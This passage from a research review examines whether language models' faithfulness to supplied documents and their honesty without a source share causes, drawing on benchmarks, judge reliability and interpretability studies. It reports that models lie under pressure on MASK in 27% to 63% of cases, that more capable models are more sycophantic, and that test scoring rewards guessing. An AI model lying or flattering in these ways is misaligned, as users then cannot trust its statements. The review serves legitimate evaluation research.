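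| Falcon-7B to its Instruct version | +0.8 | −2.8 |

Larger models scored higher on both faithfulness and factuality in all four comparisons, as we would expect if general ability drives both. Tuning moved the two scores in opposite directions in three of seven cases. The clearest case is Mistral-7B, whose Instruct version gained 4.6 points on faithfulness and lost 4.7 on factuality. Hong and colleagues trace the gain mainly to instruction following and summarising, and the loss to closed-book questions and judging statements. The model's score on TriviaQA fell from 71% to 52%.

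Tuning may involve a trade-off, but results from the other tuned models are too mixed to establish one. About 8 of Vicuna's 11.3 points come from TriviaQA, where its base model's score is suspect. The faithfulness score is also a loose measure. It counts obedience to formatting instructions, and it grades summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words they share, in order, with a reference summary. A tuned model can improve on both without following documents more closely. Later experiments that train one ability and then measure the other are a better test for a trade-off.

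Greater ability can also work against faithfulness. In one task, MemoTrap, a model must depart from text it has memorised. The smallest GPT-Neo model scored 76% and the largest 52%. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to larger models having stored more knowledge and so depending less on the prompt.

### Ability improves accuracy more than honesty

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether tests that developers present as measuring safety mostly measure ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined these into one capability score per model, using the weights that made the combined score vary most between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test scores. They then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores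 and their scores on each safety test.

TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, correlated with capability at 0.81, higher than the average correlation of 0.68 among the general tests themselves. A developer could therefore raise TruthfulQA scores by building a more capable model. QuALITY, which tests whether a model has understood a long passage, correlated with capability at 0.89. If capability were the only link between these two tests, they would still correlate at roughly 0.81 × 0.89, or 0.72. A test with a document and a test without one can therefore correlate highly even if no shared honesty trait affects both scores.

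Measures of what a model tends to do, rather than what it knows, gave different results. More capable models more often repeated the answer the user preferred (sycophancy), and resistance to sycophancy correlated with capability at −0.67. For calibration, the result depended on the formula. The Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between stated probabilities and outcomes, correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure close to the expected calibration error correlated at only 0.20. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so it largely ranks models by accuracy.

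The same group later built MASK to separate lying from being wrong. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable statement, such as what the US poverty rate was in 2020. In one prompt, the researchers put the model in a situation that rewards a false answer, for instance by asking it to write a misleading press statement. In other prompts, they ask about the same fact neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if the fact has a yes-or-no answer. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A language model extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares the claims. The model has lied if its claim under pressure differs from its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief differs from the truth.

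Ren and colleagues tested ten leading models of early 2025 on MASK and found that they lied on between 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest (rank correlations of 0.87 and −0.60). The automatic labels matched human labels in 86% of the 150 cases checked. When the researchers removed the pressure to lie and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answers agreed with the labels 84% of the time.

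The negative correlation may overstate how much scale harms honesty. A model counts as honest on any example where it evades the question or has no consistent belief, and Ren and colleagues found that larger models give consistent answers more often. Smaller models can therefore be scored as lying on fewer examples. The result is still evidence against the idea that honesty improves automatically with ability.

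MASK also measures a different failure from bluffing, because a model that makes up an answer it doesn't know usually has no stable belief to contradict. One of MASK's six kinds of prompt is closer to a grounded task. It privately gives the model specific facts and encourages it to tell the user something else, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), so an honest answer is also faithful to the supplied facts. No single kind of prompt accounted for a disproportionate share of the lies, so having the facts in the prompt did not seem to make models less likely to lie.

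AA-Omniscience tests bluffing more directly, and it also shows that knowledge and willingness to abstain don't always go together. Among models with published weights, Jackson and colleagues found that larger models are more accurate but do not consistently have lower rates of answering wrongly instead of abstaining. They also compared the Omniscience Index with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, then a composite of ten tests of general ability. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b scored well on the Intelligence Index but poorly on the Omniscience Index because they guessed often. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that trails newer ones on general tasks, did well on the Omniscience Index because its rate of answering wrongly instead of abstaining was only 51%, one of the lowest at the time.

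General ability could therefore explain why FACTS grounding is mildly related to accuracy but not to abstention. The FACTS image test can serve as a crude measure of ability, and it correlates at about 0.4 with grounding and 0.5 with closed-book accuracy. If ability were the only link between grounding and accuracy, they would correlate at about 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5). The observed correlation is 0.33, which leaves little for a trait specific to making things up to explain.

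### Judges that miss unsupported claims

The second possibility is that a real link exists and poor measurement hides it. The FACTS grounding test is weakest at detecting ungrounded answers. Cheng and colleagues checked their judges on 320 responses, 68 of which humans rated as ungrounded. At detecting ungrounded responses, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 score of 46 out of 100 and GPT-5 had 50. Flagging every response as ungrounded would have scored 35. The published figures imply the following counts.

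| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught (of 68) | Grounded responses wrongly flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 |

So more than half of each judge's flags were false alarms. The judges in the test's first version did worse, with F1 scores of 25 to 34 on ungrounded responses.

Errors like these do limited damage to a correlation if they affect all models equally. Averaged over the two judges, a grounded response passed 78% of the time and an ungrounded one 42%, so a perfectly faithful model would score 78 and a completely unfaithful one 42. The differences between models shrink to about a third of their true size, which gives chance a larger effect but otherwise leaves the models' order and r unchanged.

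The correlation weakens when judges are harsher on some models than on others, perhaps because of the models' writing style. This may have happened in FACTS, where OpenAI's o4 mini scored 29, well below the supposed minimum of 42. Either the judges were harsher on its responses than on those in the validation set, or many of its responses failed the separate check for evasive answers.

Closed-book answers are short and easier to grade. When Cheng and colleagues replaced their single grader with a panel of three models from different companies, the relative performance of the tested models stayed the same.

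*FaithBench* shows how hard it can be to judge summaries. Bao and colleagues chose passages whose summaries automatic detectors disagreed about, then had people label the summaries. The best detector's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of hallucinated summaries it catches and the share of sound ones it passes) was 58%, where guessing gives 50%. Before discussion, agreement between annotators was sometimes no better than chance. Afterwards it reached 0.68 for a simple division into acceptable and unwanted, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

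The selection makes this a worst case. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 80% to 85% on three other collections of summaries, compared with 63% on the clear-cut cases in FaithBench. Tamber, Bao and colleagues also built a better judge, FaithJudge, by showing a language model how people had labelled other summaries of the same article. It reached 84% on FaithBench but works only for articles that people have already annotated.

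A correlation across models depends more on how the models are ranked than on any single verdict. Tamber and colleagues found that, among the 45 possible pairs of ten models, FaithJudge ordered 6 differently from the human labels and Vectara's original leaderboard ordered 16 differently. A random ranking would reverse 22 or 23 on average. But the earlier FaithBench results, which count only unwanted hallucinations, differ from Vectara's order in only 5 pairs. How well a leaderboard agrees with people therefore depends heavily on which hallucinations one counts.

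### Metrics that disagree with one another

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of automatic metric on four datasets, using responses from 37 models and existing labelled collections. Some metrics count the words that a response shares with its source. Others compare meanings, generate questions to check the response, use a trained classifier, or use a verdict from GPT-4. The researchers also combined several metrics into one score.

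The metrics mostly had little or no correlation with one another. Two of them agreed on more than 80% of their correct verdicts in some dialogue data, but only because both labelled every response a hallucination and most responses were hallucinations. GPT-4 matched human labels best, with an average F1 of 0.74, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for guessing. It was also the only metric that consistently rated larger models as more faithful in both datasets where the researchers tested this. Whether faithfulness appears to improve with model size can therefore depend on the metric.

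Many of these metrics are cruder than the judges that current leaderboards use, so the result casts more doubt on older comparisons. The Hallucinations Leaderboard, for instance, uses word overlap to score its summarising tasks. Refusals can also produce conflicting scores. Google's early Gemma models often declined to answer, so they scored well with GPT-4 and the classifier but poorly on a metric that compares a response's meaning with the source.

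### Faithfulness gained by refusing

A refusal contains no unsupported claims, so some tests count it as faithful. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) measured the effect by inserting invented facts into Balzac's *La Comédie humaine* and asking four models about them. They ran every quiz twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with an added instruction not to make anything up.

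With the instruction, GPT-5 mini's faithfulness score rose from 74% to 90%, but the share of stated facts it found fell from 96% to 90%, and from 89% to 72% when the text filled the model's entire input limit of 272,000 tokens. The model had started declining questions that the text answered. The instruction barely changed Gemini 2.5 Flash, which went from 86.5% to 87% on faithfulness and still found 98% of the facts. The exact figures are less certain because GPT-5 mini graded the answers, including its own.

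GPT-5 mini also abstained more than any other model on the FACTS closed-book questions. It may decline readily in both settings, in which case a tendency to refuse, rather than truthfulness, would connect the two kinds of test. The way a test scores refusals can also change the correlation. If refusals count as faithful, a model that declines readily scores better on both tests, which makes the correlation look stronger. If they count as failures, as in FACTS, the model scores worse on grounding while its wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate improves, which makes the correlation look weaker.

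### How much a noisy test can hide

The attenuation formula gives the effect of unreliable tests on a correlation:

r_observed = r_true × √(reliability_x × reliability_y)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a test's scores that reflects real differences between models. It can be estimated by correlating scores on two equally good versions of the test. Artificial Analysis reports a correlation of 0.991 between scores on the public and private questions of AA-Omniscience v1.1, across 86 models. The margins of error on the FACTS grounding scores imply a reliability of about 0.99. If both tests in a comparison were that reliable, a true correlation of 0.8 would be measured as about 0.79, so the luck of which questions were chosen cannot explain the weak link.

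Those figures overstate reliability, because a judge biased against one model will be biased against it on both halves of the test. Comparing different tests of faithfulness would give a better estimate, and the existing ones agree poorly. Suppose the actual reliability is 0.5 for a grounded test and 0.9 for a closed-book test. A true correlation of 0.8 would then be multiplied by the square root of 0.5 × 0.9, which is about 0.67, and would appear as 0.54.

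Correcting for noise would raise the FACTS correlation with accuracy from 0.33 to 0.33 / 0.67, or 0.49. General ability would still explain part of this moderate link. The correlation with the wrong-instead-of-abstaining rate would change only from −0.11 to −0.16. Noise alone could shrink a true correlation of −0.8 to −0.11 only if the grounded test had a reliability of about 0.02, which would make it almost pure error.

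The small number of models is a bigger obstacle than noise. With only 15 models, the 95% interval around −0.11 is already wide, and the same correction widens it to between −0.9 and 0.6. Weak judges and a small sample could therefore together hide a strong link between faithfulness and abstention.

The formula also assumes that errors on the two tests are unrelated. On FACTS they may be related, because Gemini models help to grade both tests. If these graders give higher scores to the style of Google's own models, the shared error would raise the correlation with accuracy, and the true figure could be below 0.33.

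## How do the two kinds of error arise inside a model?

Comparing models' scores can't settle whether one weakness causes both kinds of error, because there are few models and the judges are uneven. Researchers can look for a shared cause more directly by examining a single model as it answers. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the position where the model will write the next one. Feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, process the information at each position and hold much of the model's parametric knowledge.

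Each of these parts adds its result to a running internal state, and the final state determines how likely each possible next token is. Researchers can record which parts are more active when the model errs, but this shows only a correlation, and the activity may be a side effect of the error. They can also strengthen, weaken or scramble a part and check whether the answer changes. A change shows that the part can affect the answer, but not that it causes the errors the model makes without intervention.

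### Answering from a document

Suppose the lawyer's contract specifies a notice period of 45 days, while most contracts in the model's training data specify 30. To summarise the contract correctly, the model has to find the right clause, copy or paraphrase "45 days" in its answer, and avoid substituting the more familiar "30 days".

Some attention heads specialise in finding information in the model's input. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) describes how researchers identify these "retrieval heads". They hide a short answer in a long, irrelevant text, ask a question about it, and score each head by how much of the answer it copies into the output. This scoring can miss heads that help a model paraphrase a passage or reason from it, and the heads it identifies in one domain do not carry over well to others. The method is therefore more useful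 for studying how models quote a document than how they summarise one.

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, tested whether unsupported claims go with low attention to the source. For each head and each new token, they calculated

lookback ratio = A_source / (A_source + A_new)

where A_source is the average attention the head gives to a token of the source, and A_new is the average it gives to a token the model has already written. If a head gives 60% of its attention to a 100-token document and 40% to the 20 tokens written so far, the averages are 0.6% and 2%, and the ratio is 0.6 / 2.6, or 0.23.

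Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, summarised 1,000 news articles and answered 2,655 questions using supplied passages. GPT-4o marked the unsupported stretches, and a simple classifier learned to recognise them from the ratios of all 1,024 attention heads. A classifier trained on the questions told supported from unsupported stretches of the summaries with an AUROC of 0.85, and one trained on the summaries reached 0.82 on the questions. Both figures fell to 0.66 when the classifiers had to judge fixed windows of eight tokens instead of the marked stretches.

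The classifier can also reduce errors. Chuang and colleagues had the model propose eight continuations at a time, each eight tokens long, and kept the one that the classifier rated most likely to be supported by the source. Out of 1,000 summaries of a different set of news articles, the number with hallucinations fell from 510 to 414. But the method chooses among continuations without changing any head's attention, so this does not show that low attention to the source causes hallucinations, only that the two are correlated.

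Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, examined what happens after a model has attended to a passage. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system supplies the documents, and kept to cases where the documents were accurate and relevant. They concentrated on two kinds of part. "Copying heads" are attention heads that tend to make the tokens they attend to more likely in the output. "Knowledge FFNs" are the later feed-forward layers whose activity correlates most strongly with hallucination. Sun and colleagues gave each kind its own score:

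external context score = similarity(attended source tokens, new token)

parametric knowledge score = difference(predictions before the layer, predictions after it)

The external context score is the cosine similarity between the internal state of the token the model is writing and the average final state of the 10% of source tokens that an attention head attends to most. Cosine similarity is 1 when two states point in the same direction. A low score means either that the head attended to the wrong part of the source or that the model didn't use the information the head retrieved.

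For the parametric knowledge score, Sun and colleagues compare the model's next-token probabilities just before and just after a feed-forward layer, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. A layer that moved the model from "45" to "30" would score high, but so would one that made a large and correct change, because the score measures how much a layer alters the prediction and not where the alteration comes from. They describe both scores as approximate.

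In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher external context scores on truthful responses than on hallucinated ones. The later feed-forward layers (FFNs) had higher parametric knowledge scores on hallucinated responses. These are correlations, but Sun and colleagues also intervened, using truthful responses. They scrambled the attention of 32 copying heads and, separately, multiplied the output of five knowledge FFNs by ten. Each change made the truthful text less likely, and by much more than the same change to neighbouring heads or FFNs.

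A tenfold increase is far outside a model's normal range, so the reverse test is more persuasive. In that test, the researchers strengthened the copying heads and weakened the knowledge FFNs whenever the two scores indicated a likely hallucination. GPT-4o compared pairs of answers and rated those produced with this change somewhat more truthful. The experiments covered only Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards.

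Sun and colleagues also checked where the model was attending when it hallucinated and found that, according to GPT-4o, the heads attended most to the relevant passage in 77.5% of cases. So the model had usually found the passage and then lost its content while writing. This is compatible with the Lookback Lens result, because the lookback ratio measures how much attention a document gets, not whether its information survives the later layers. If this loss is the more common fault, a model could be very good at searching documents and still unreliable at reporting what they contain.

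One of their comparisons suggests a possible link with closed-book performance. In truthful responses to questions that Llama could also answer without the document, the copying heads used the document more, and the knowledge FFNs added less, than in hallucinated responses. This doesn't show that knowing a fact helps a model report it faithfully, because comparing truthful responses with hallucinated ones can't separate the effect of knowing the answer from the effect of getting it right. A better test would compare known and unknown facts among the truthful responses.

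### Competition between the document and memory

Researchers usually study how memory overrides a source by putting a false statement in the prompt, so that the answer in the text differs from the one the model learned in training. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, found some attention heads that push the model towards the remembered answer ("memory heads") and others that push it towards the answer in the prompt ("in-context heads"). When they turned down a single memory head on 62,992 examples, more than 80% of the predictions switched to the answer in the prompt, and the model never gave the remembered one.

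This intervention suggests a trade-off. The change that made the model follow its prompt also stopped it from using what it knew, which it must do to answer a closed-book question. A model could therefore become more faithful by relying less on its memory, without becoming more honest, and it might become less accurate.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) likewise traces the contest to a handful of heads. Four strongly favour the false statement, and two strongly favour the remembered fact. The heads that favour the false statement attend to the word they copy. The two that favour the fact also attend mainly to the false word, which suggests that they suppress it. A head can therefore attend strongly to a source while suppressing its content, so a high lookback ratio is not always a sign of faithfulness.

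*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reproduces the main result, that strengthening or weakening such heads changes how often the model gives the fact. It also examines whether the heads suppress false statements in particular or copying in general. If they suppress copying in general, strengthening them to make a model more truthful would also make it less faithful to accurate documents.

Information from the context and information from memory also seem to travel by partly separate routes. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) ranks attention heads by their importance for each answer, takes the top 5% in each ranking, and locates the conflict where the two flows of information merge. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) finds that a model uses different circuits, or sets of connected parts, when it answers from the context than when it ignores it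 and answers from memory.

But the roles of heads are not fixed. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2025 that a small change in how strongly the prompt contradicts the model's memory can turn a context head into a memory head, or the reverse, and that the effects of several interventions do not simply add up. Results from turning down a single head may therefore not extend to other prompts. The strength of the memory also correlates with how often a model follows the context. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), a Llama model followed the context in 85% of cases when its certainty about the competing fact was low and in 54% when it was high.

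Conflict between the source and the model's memory explains only some unfaithful answers. If a leaflet doesn't name the architect of the Sydney Opera House and a model's summary says it was Jørn Utzon, the summary doesn't contradict the leaflet. The model has filled a gap from memory instead of leaving out a claim that its source doesn't support. This resembles inventing an answer to a closed-book question.

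### Answering from memory

When the lawyer asks about court rulings without supplying a document, the model has to detect whether it has information about the subject, retrieve the fact and decide whether to answer.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied whether Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google, internally distinguishes names it knows from names it doesn't. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many separate features, to look for features that respond to only one of the two groups.

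They found features that were active almost exclusively on known names and others that were active almost exclusively on unknown ones. The best of these showed this pattern for all four kinds of name and were in the model's middle layers. "Michael Jordan" activates a known-name feature, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activates an unknown-name feature.

Changing the features changed whether the model answered. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller, 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Without intervention, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, an invented player, but it made up an answer when the researchers strengthened the known-name feature. The larger Gemma model and a Llama model showed similar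 but weaker effects.

The features also affect retrieval. In Gemma 2, early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads retrieve facts from that token. The later heads attend less to unknown names, and strengthening the unknown-name feature makes them attend less even to known names. Failing to recognise a subject can therefore also block the recall of facts about it.

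Retrieval can fail for other reasons too. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations by what the training data contained. In a Type A error, the right fact was in the data but the model got it wrong. In a Type B error, the data contained the wrong fact, or the model took a fact out of context. In a Type C error, the data contained neither the right fact nor the wrong one, and the model made something up.

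A model that repeats a falsehood from its training data may be making an honest mistake, and training it to abstain would help only if it had some sign that the claim was doubtful. An invented ruling (Type C) is a better candidate for abstention, because the model had nothing to recall. A Type A error could be a bluff or an honest mistake, because the model may not have learned a fact that appears in its training data. This classification compares errors with training data and doesn't intervene on the model, so it can suggest where an error came from but can't show what happened inside the model.

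The last step is the decision to answer. In a 2025 study published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers asked one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which sport Michael Batkin plays. Batkin is not a known athlete, and the model apologised and declined to answer. When they gave it the same question as a sentence to complete, outside the assistant conversation format, it wrote "Pickleball". A model trained to continue text guesses by default, and later training teaches the assistant to decline instead.

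The researchers traced the refusal to "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a person addresses the model as an assistant. A name the model knows, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the default and let the model answer. Activating the known-answer features for Michael Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess, while weakening them for Michael Jordan sometimes made it respond with words that suggested uncertainty.

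This mechanism can misfire when a subject is familiar but the requested fact is not. The model declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a lesser-known researcher. When asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy didn't write. Karpathy's name had activated some of the known-answer features, though more weakly than Jordan's did. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper.

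The Karpathy case falls between a bluff and an honest mistake. The model had a mechanism for declining to answer, but familiarity with the name suppressed it. The weaker activation suggests some doubt that the answer did not express. Whether that doubt counts as the model "knowing" that it didn't know depends on how "knowing" is defined.

The evidence comes from a few prompts, and the researchers report that they needed interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their results do agree with those of Ferrando and colleagues, who studied different models and found that features present before chat training influence refusals afterward. Neither group gave its models a document, so the results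 don't show whether a passage that mentions a subject also switches off the tendency to decline.

### Why models learn to guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why models guess so often even though they can learn to decline. The first is how they are trained on text. To avoid false statements, a model must tell them apart from true ones, and for some facts nothing in the text allows this. The date of an obscure ruling, for example, follows no pattern, so a wrong date looks as plausible as the right one. Even a model that has learned the patterns of language well will therefore make some errors.

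The second part explains why later training doesn't remove these errors. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model tuned to do well on such tests learns to guess, as a student does in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right, and a right answer earns one point. Its expected score from guessing is 0.3 points minus 0.7 times the penalty for a wrong answer.

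| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score from guessing | Score from abstaining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 | 0 | Guess |
| One point | 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 | 0 | Abstain |

If a model has a 30% chance of guessing each answer correctly, guessing on 100 questions gains 30 points on average when wrong answers carry no penalty and loses 40 when each carries a one-point penalty. With a penalty of k points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above k / (1 + k). That threshold is zero with no penalty, 50% with a one-point penalty and 75% with a three-point penalty. The Omniscience Index has a one-point penalty, so a model gets the highest expected score by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%.

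Many prominent tests, like FACTS closed-book accuracy, have no penalty for wrong answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which use exam-style questions, and SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. Kalai and colleagues therefore want developers of the main tests to change their scoring. They think another hallucination test would not help much while the tests that dominate leaderboards still reward guessing.

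The arithmetic is certain, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing comes from grading. An experiment that trained the same model under different penalties would strengthen the argument. The drop in guessing from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't enough to determine the effect of grading, because it doesn't show what Google changed.

The all-or-nothing rule in FACTS Grounding discourages doubtful claims, because adding one to an otherwise complete answer can turn a pass into a fail. On the closed-book test, a doubtful answer can raise the score but not lower it. A developer that tunes a model for both scores could therefore teach it to be careful with documents and to guess from memory. This would fit the results of the three Gemini models on FACTS. It would also mean that training can make a model more restrained in one setting than in the other, even if the same mechanism controls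 restraint in both.

### Testing both failures in one model

A model uses different mechanisms to find and copy a passage than to recognise a name and recall a fact. If the two kinds of error share a cause, it most likely lies in the decision to make a claim without support.

Some evidence suggests that the decision to decline a question is partly independent of the reason for declining. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared a model's internal states on pairs of questions that differ in one detail. For example, "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" has an answer, but the same question about the invented *Starlight Reverie* does not. They averaged the differences over 64 pairs to get a "missing knowledge" direction, and calculated similar directions for ambiguous questions and harmful requests.

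Adding one of these directions to the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, could make the model abstain more, and subtracting one made it abstain less. Directions for one reason also affected abstention for the others, while random directions had no effect. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about two of the reasons, describing a common commitment to refuse, to which the model then adds parts specific to lack of knowledge or to safety. If different reasons for declining share part of a mechanism, the model might also use it when a document doesn't contain the answer, but these experiments do not test that.

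In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) come closer, because they test the same models with and without documents. One set of questions comes with no document and has no definitive answer. Another comes with a passage that looks relevant but lacks the answer. A third needs facts from several documents, one of which they remove. The ten models come from five families and have 3 to 14 billion parameters.

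Before the model writes anything, it has already assigned a score to every possible first token. Nguyen and colleagues take the highest-scoring token that would begin an answer and the highest-scoring one that would begin an admission of ignorance, and subtract:

margin = score of the best answering token − score of the best abstaining token

A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering, and the margin's sign matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases. The margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81 across all models and tests. But it was still positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41% for a small Gemma model. So the models contained some information about which questions they should decline, but often answered them anyway.

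To find the parts responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and feed-forward layer. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then applied pressure to close all the gates or open them all. Parts whose gates stayed open despite pressure to close promote answering, and those whose gates stayed closed despite pressure to open promote abstaining. These parts made up a median of 5.2% of each model.

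In all ten models that Nguyen and colleagues studied, parts that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers than parts that promote abstaining, which are often too weak to reverse the decision. In one example, a Qwen model still had a margin of +3.25 in favour of answering an unanswerable question after the later parts had acted. This order fits only loosely with Anthropic's account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which declining seems to be the default and familiarity overrides it. Different models, or different kinds of question, may explain the difference.

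The evidence is stronger for the parts of the model that promote answering than for those that promote abstaining. In the study, amplifying the answering parts tenfold almost always stopped the model from declining answerable questions. Amplifying the abstaining parts, even a thousandfold, had little effect on how often it answered unanswerable ones.

The study's tests also cover only part of each failure. The test without a document uses questions that have no definitive answer, not questions whose answers the model has forgotten or never learned. The two tests with documents use passages that lack the answer, so they don't cover cases where the model misreports a passage, such as by changing a contract's 45 days to 30. Even if the same circuit operates in all three tests, some of its parts might matter only with a document and others only without one. The study supports the view that similar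 mechanisms may lead a model to answer without adequate support in both settings, but it provides little evidence about how a model loses the content of a passage it has already found.

Another intervention affects both settings. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons, the units that make up feed-forward layers, whose activity distinguishes wrong closed-book answers from right ones. Fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons were enough to predict errors with some success. They then multiplied these neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3 in six models. Stronger activity generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise, follow a misleading passage, abandon a right answer when the user objected, and comply with harmful requests.

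Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote a general tendency to go along with the user. But a model that follows a misleading passage is faithful to its source. If their account is right, the same tendency that leads a model to invent answers can also make it more faithful when the document is wrong. This tendency would then raise scores on faithfulness tests that use such documents and lower scores on honesty tests that give no source.

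*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for caution about these neurons. Cavus and colleagues repeated the search in two 4-billion-parameter models. The neurons they found again predicted errors, but switching them off changed accuracy very little. In Gemma 3 4B, accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, and switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Accuracy fell rather than rose, perhaps partly because the grading counted refusals as wrong. Of the 22 neurons they selected across three sets of questions, 19 were closely correlated with other activity, so the signal also appears elsewhere in the model. Cavus and colleagues did not repeat the test that bears on faithfulness, which uses misleading passages.

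Other papers from 2026 cover both failures but don't look for the parts of the model that cause them. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* includes questions about facts a model may lack and questions about a value missing from a supplied document. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* tests measures of uncertainty on answers written with and without documents. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* lists as an open question how a model's internal activity when it lacks knowledge differs from its activity when it fails to use its context.

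Present evidence suggests that faithfulness and honesty depend on mostly different mechanisms until the last step, which determines whether the model makes a claim. These differences are enough to explain how a model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. The shared last step could still link faithfulness and honesty, provided training teaches the same restraint in both settings.

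| Step | With a document | Without a document | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find support | Retrieval heads locate the passage | Features mark the subject as known or unknown | Interventions for the known and unknown features; correlation for the lookback ratio |
| Use it | Copying heads carry the content into the answer | Later heads fetch facts about the subject | Interventions by Sun and colleagues and Ferrando and colleagues; correlation for the finding that models usually attend to the right passage |
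| Role of memory | Can override the document or add to it | Supplies the answer | Interventions on memory heads; correlation for the effect of certainty and for HALoGEN's error types |
| Decide whether to make the claim (partly shared) | May answer although the passage lacks the answer | May answer although the fact is missing | Interventions by Nguyen and colleagues in both settings; no proof that the same parts decide in each |
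| Incentive from typical grading | An extra unsupported claim can fail the whole response | A guess can only gain if wrong answers cost nothing | Arithmetic and scoring rules, not experiments on models |

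## Does one internal signal mark both kinds of error?

If a model uses the same final step to decide whether to make a claim, with or without a document, its internal state might contain one general signal that a claim is unsupported. Researchers look for such signals with probes, small classifiers trained to detect a property from a model's internal activity. If the signal exists, a probe trained on claims that a document doesn't support should also detect answers that a model invents from memory.

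### How a probe works

To train a probe, researchers collect a model's outputs and label each one as an error or not. They also record the model's internal state at a chosen layer and token, as a list h of several thousand numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a score:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until errors tend to score high and sound claims tend to score low. The weights define a direction in the space of possible internal states, and a state that lies further along it gets a higher score.

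A probe score of 0.8 means that, judging by the training examples, an internal state like this one accompanies an error about 80% of the time. The score is not the model's own confidence. A probe can also be accurate without detecting support or truth, because some other feature may correlate with errors in its dataset.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found such a feature in RAGTruth, a collection of responses that people have checked against a source. Llama-2-7B made unsupported claims in 86% of the texts it wrote from structured data, but in only about half of its answers and summaries. Flagging all the texts written from structured data and no others gives an AUROC of 0.71. The detector that Sun and colleagues built from copying heads and knowledge FFNs scores 0.73 to 0.75, and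 its token-level version scores only 0.40 to 0.64 within each task. This weakens the detector's scores as evidence of a hallucination signal, but doesn't affect the evidence from interventions on the model.

Researchers can guard against this mistake with a transfer test, in which they train a probe on one task and test it on another. A feature peculiar to the first task is unlikely to help on the second.

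### Transfer between tasks that supply a source

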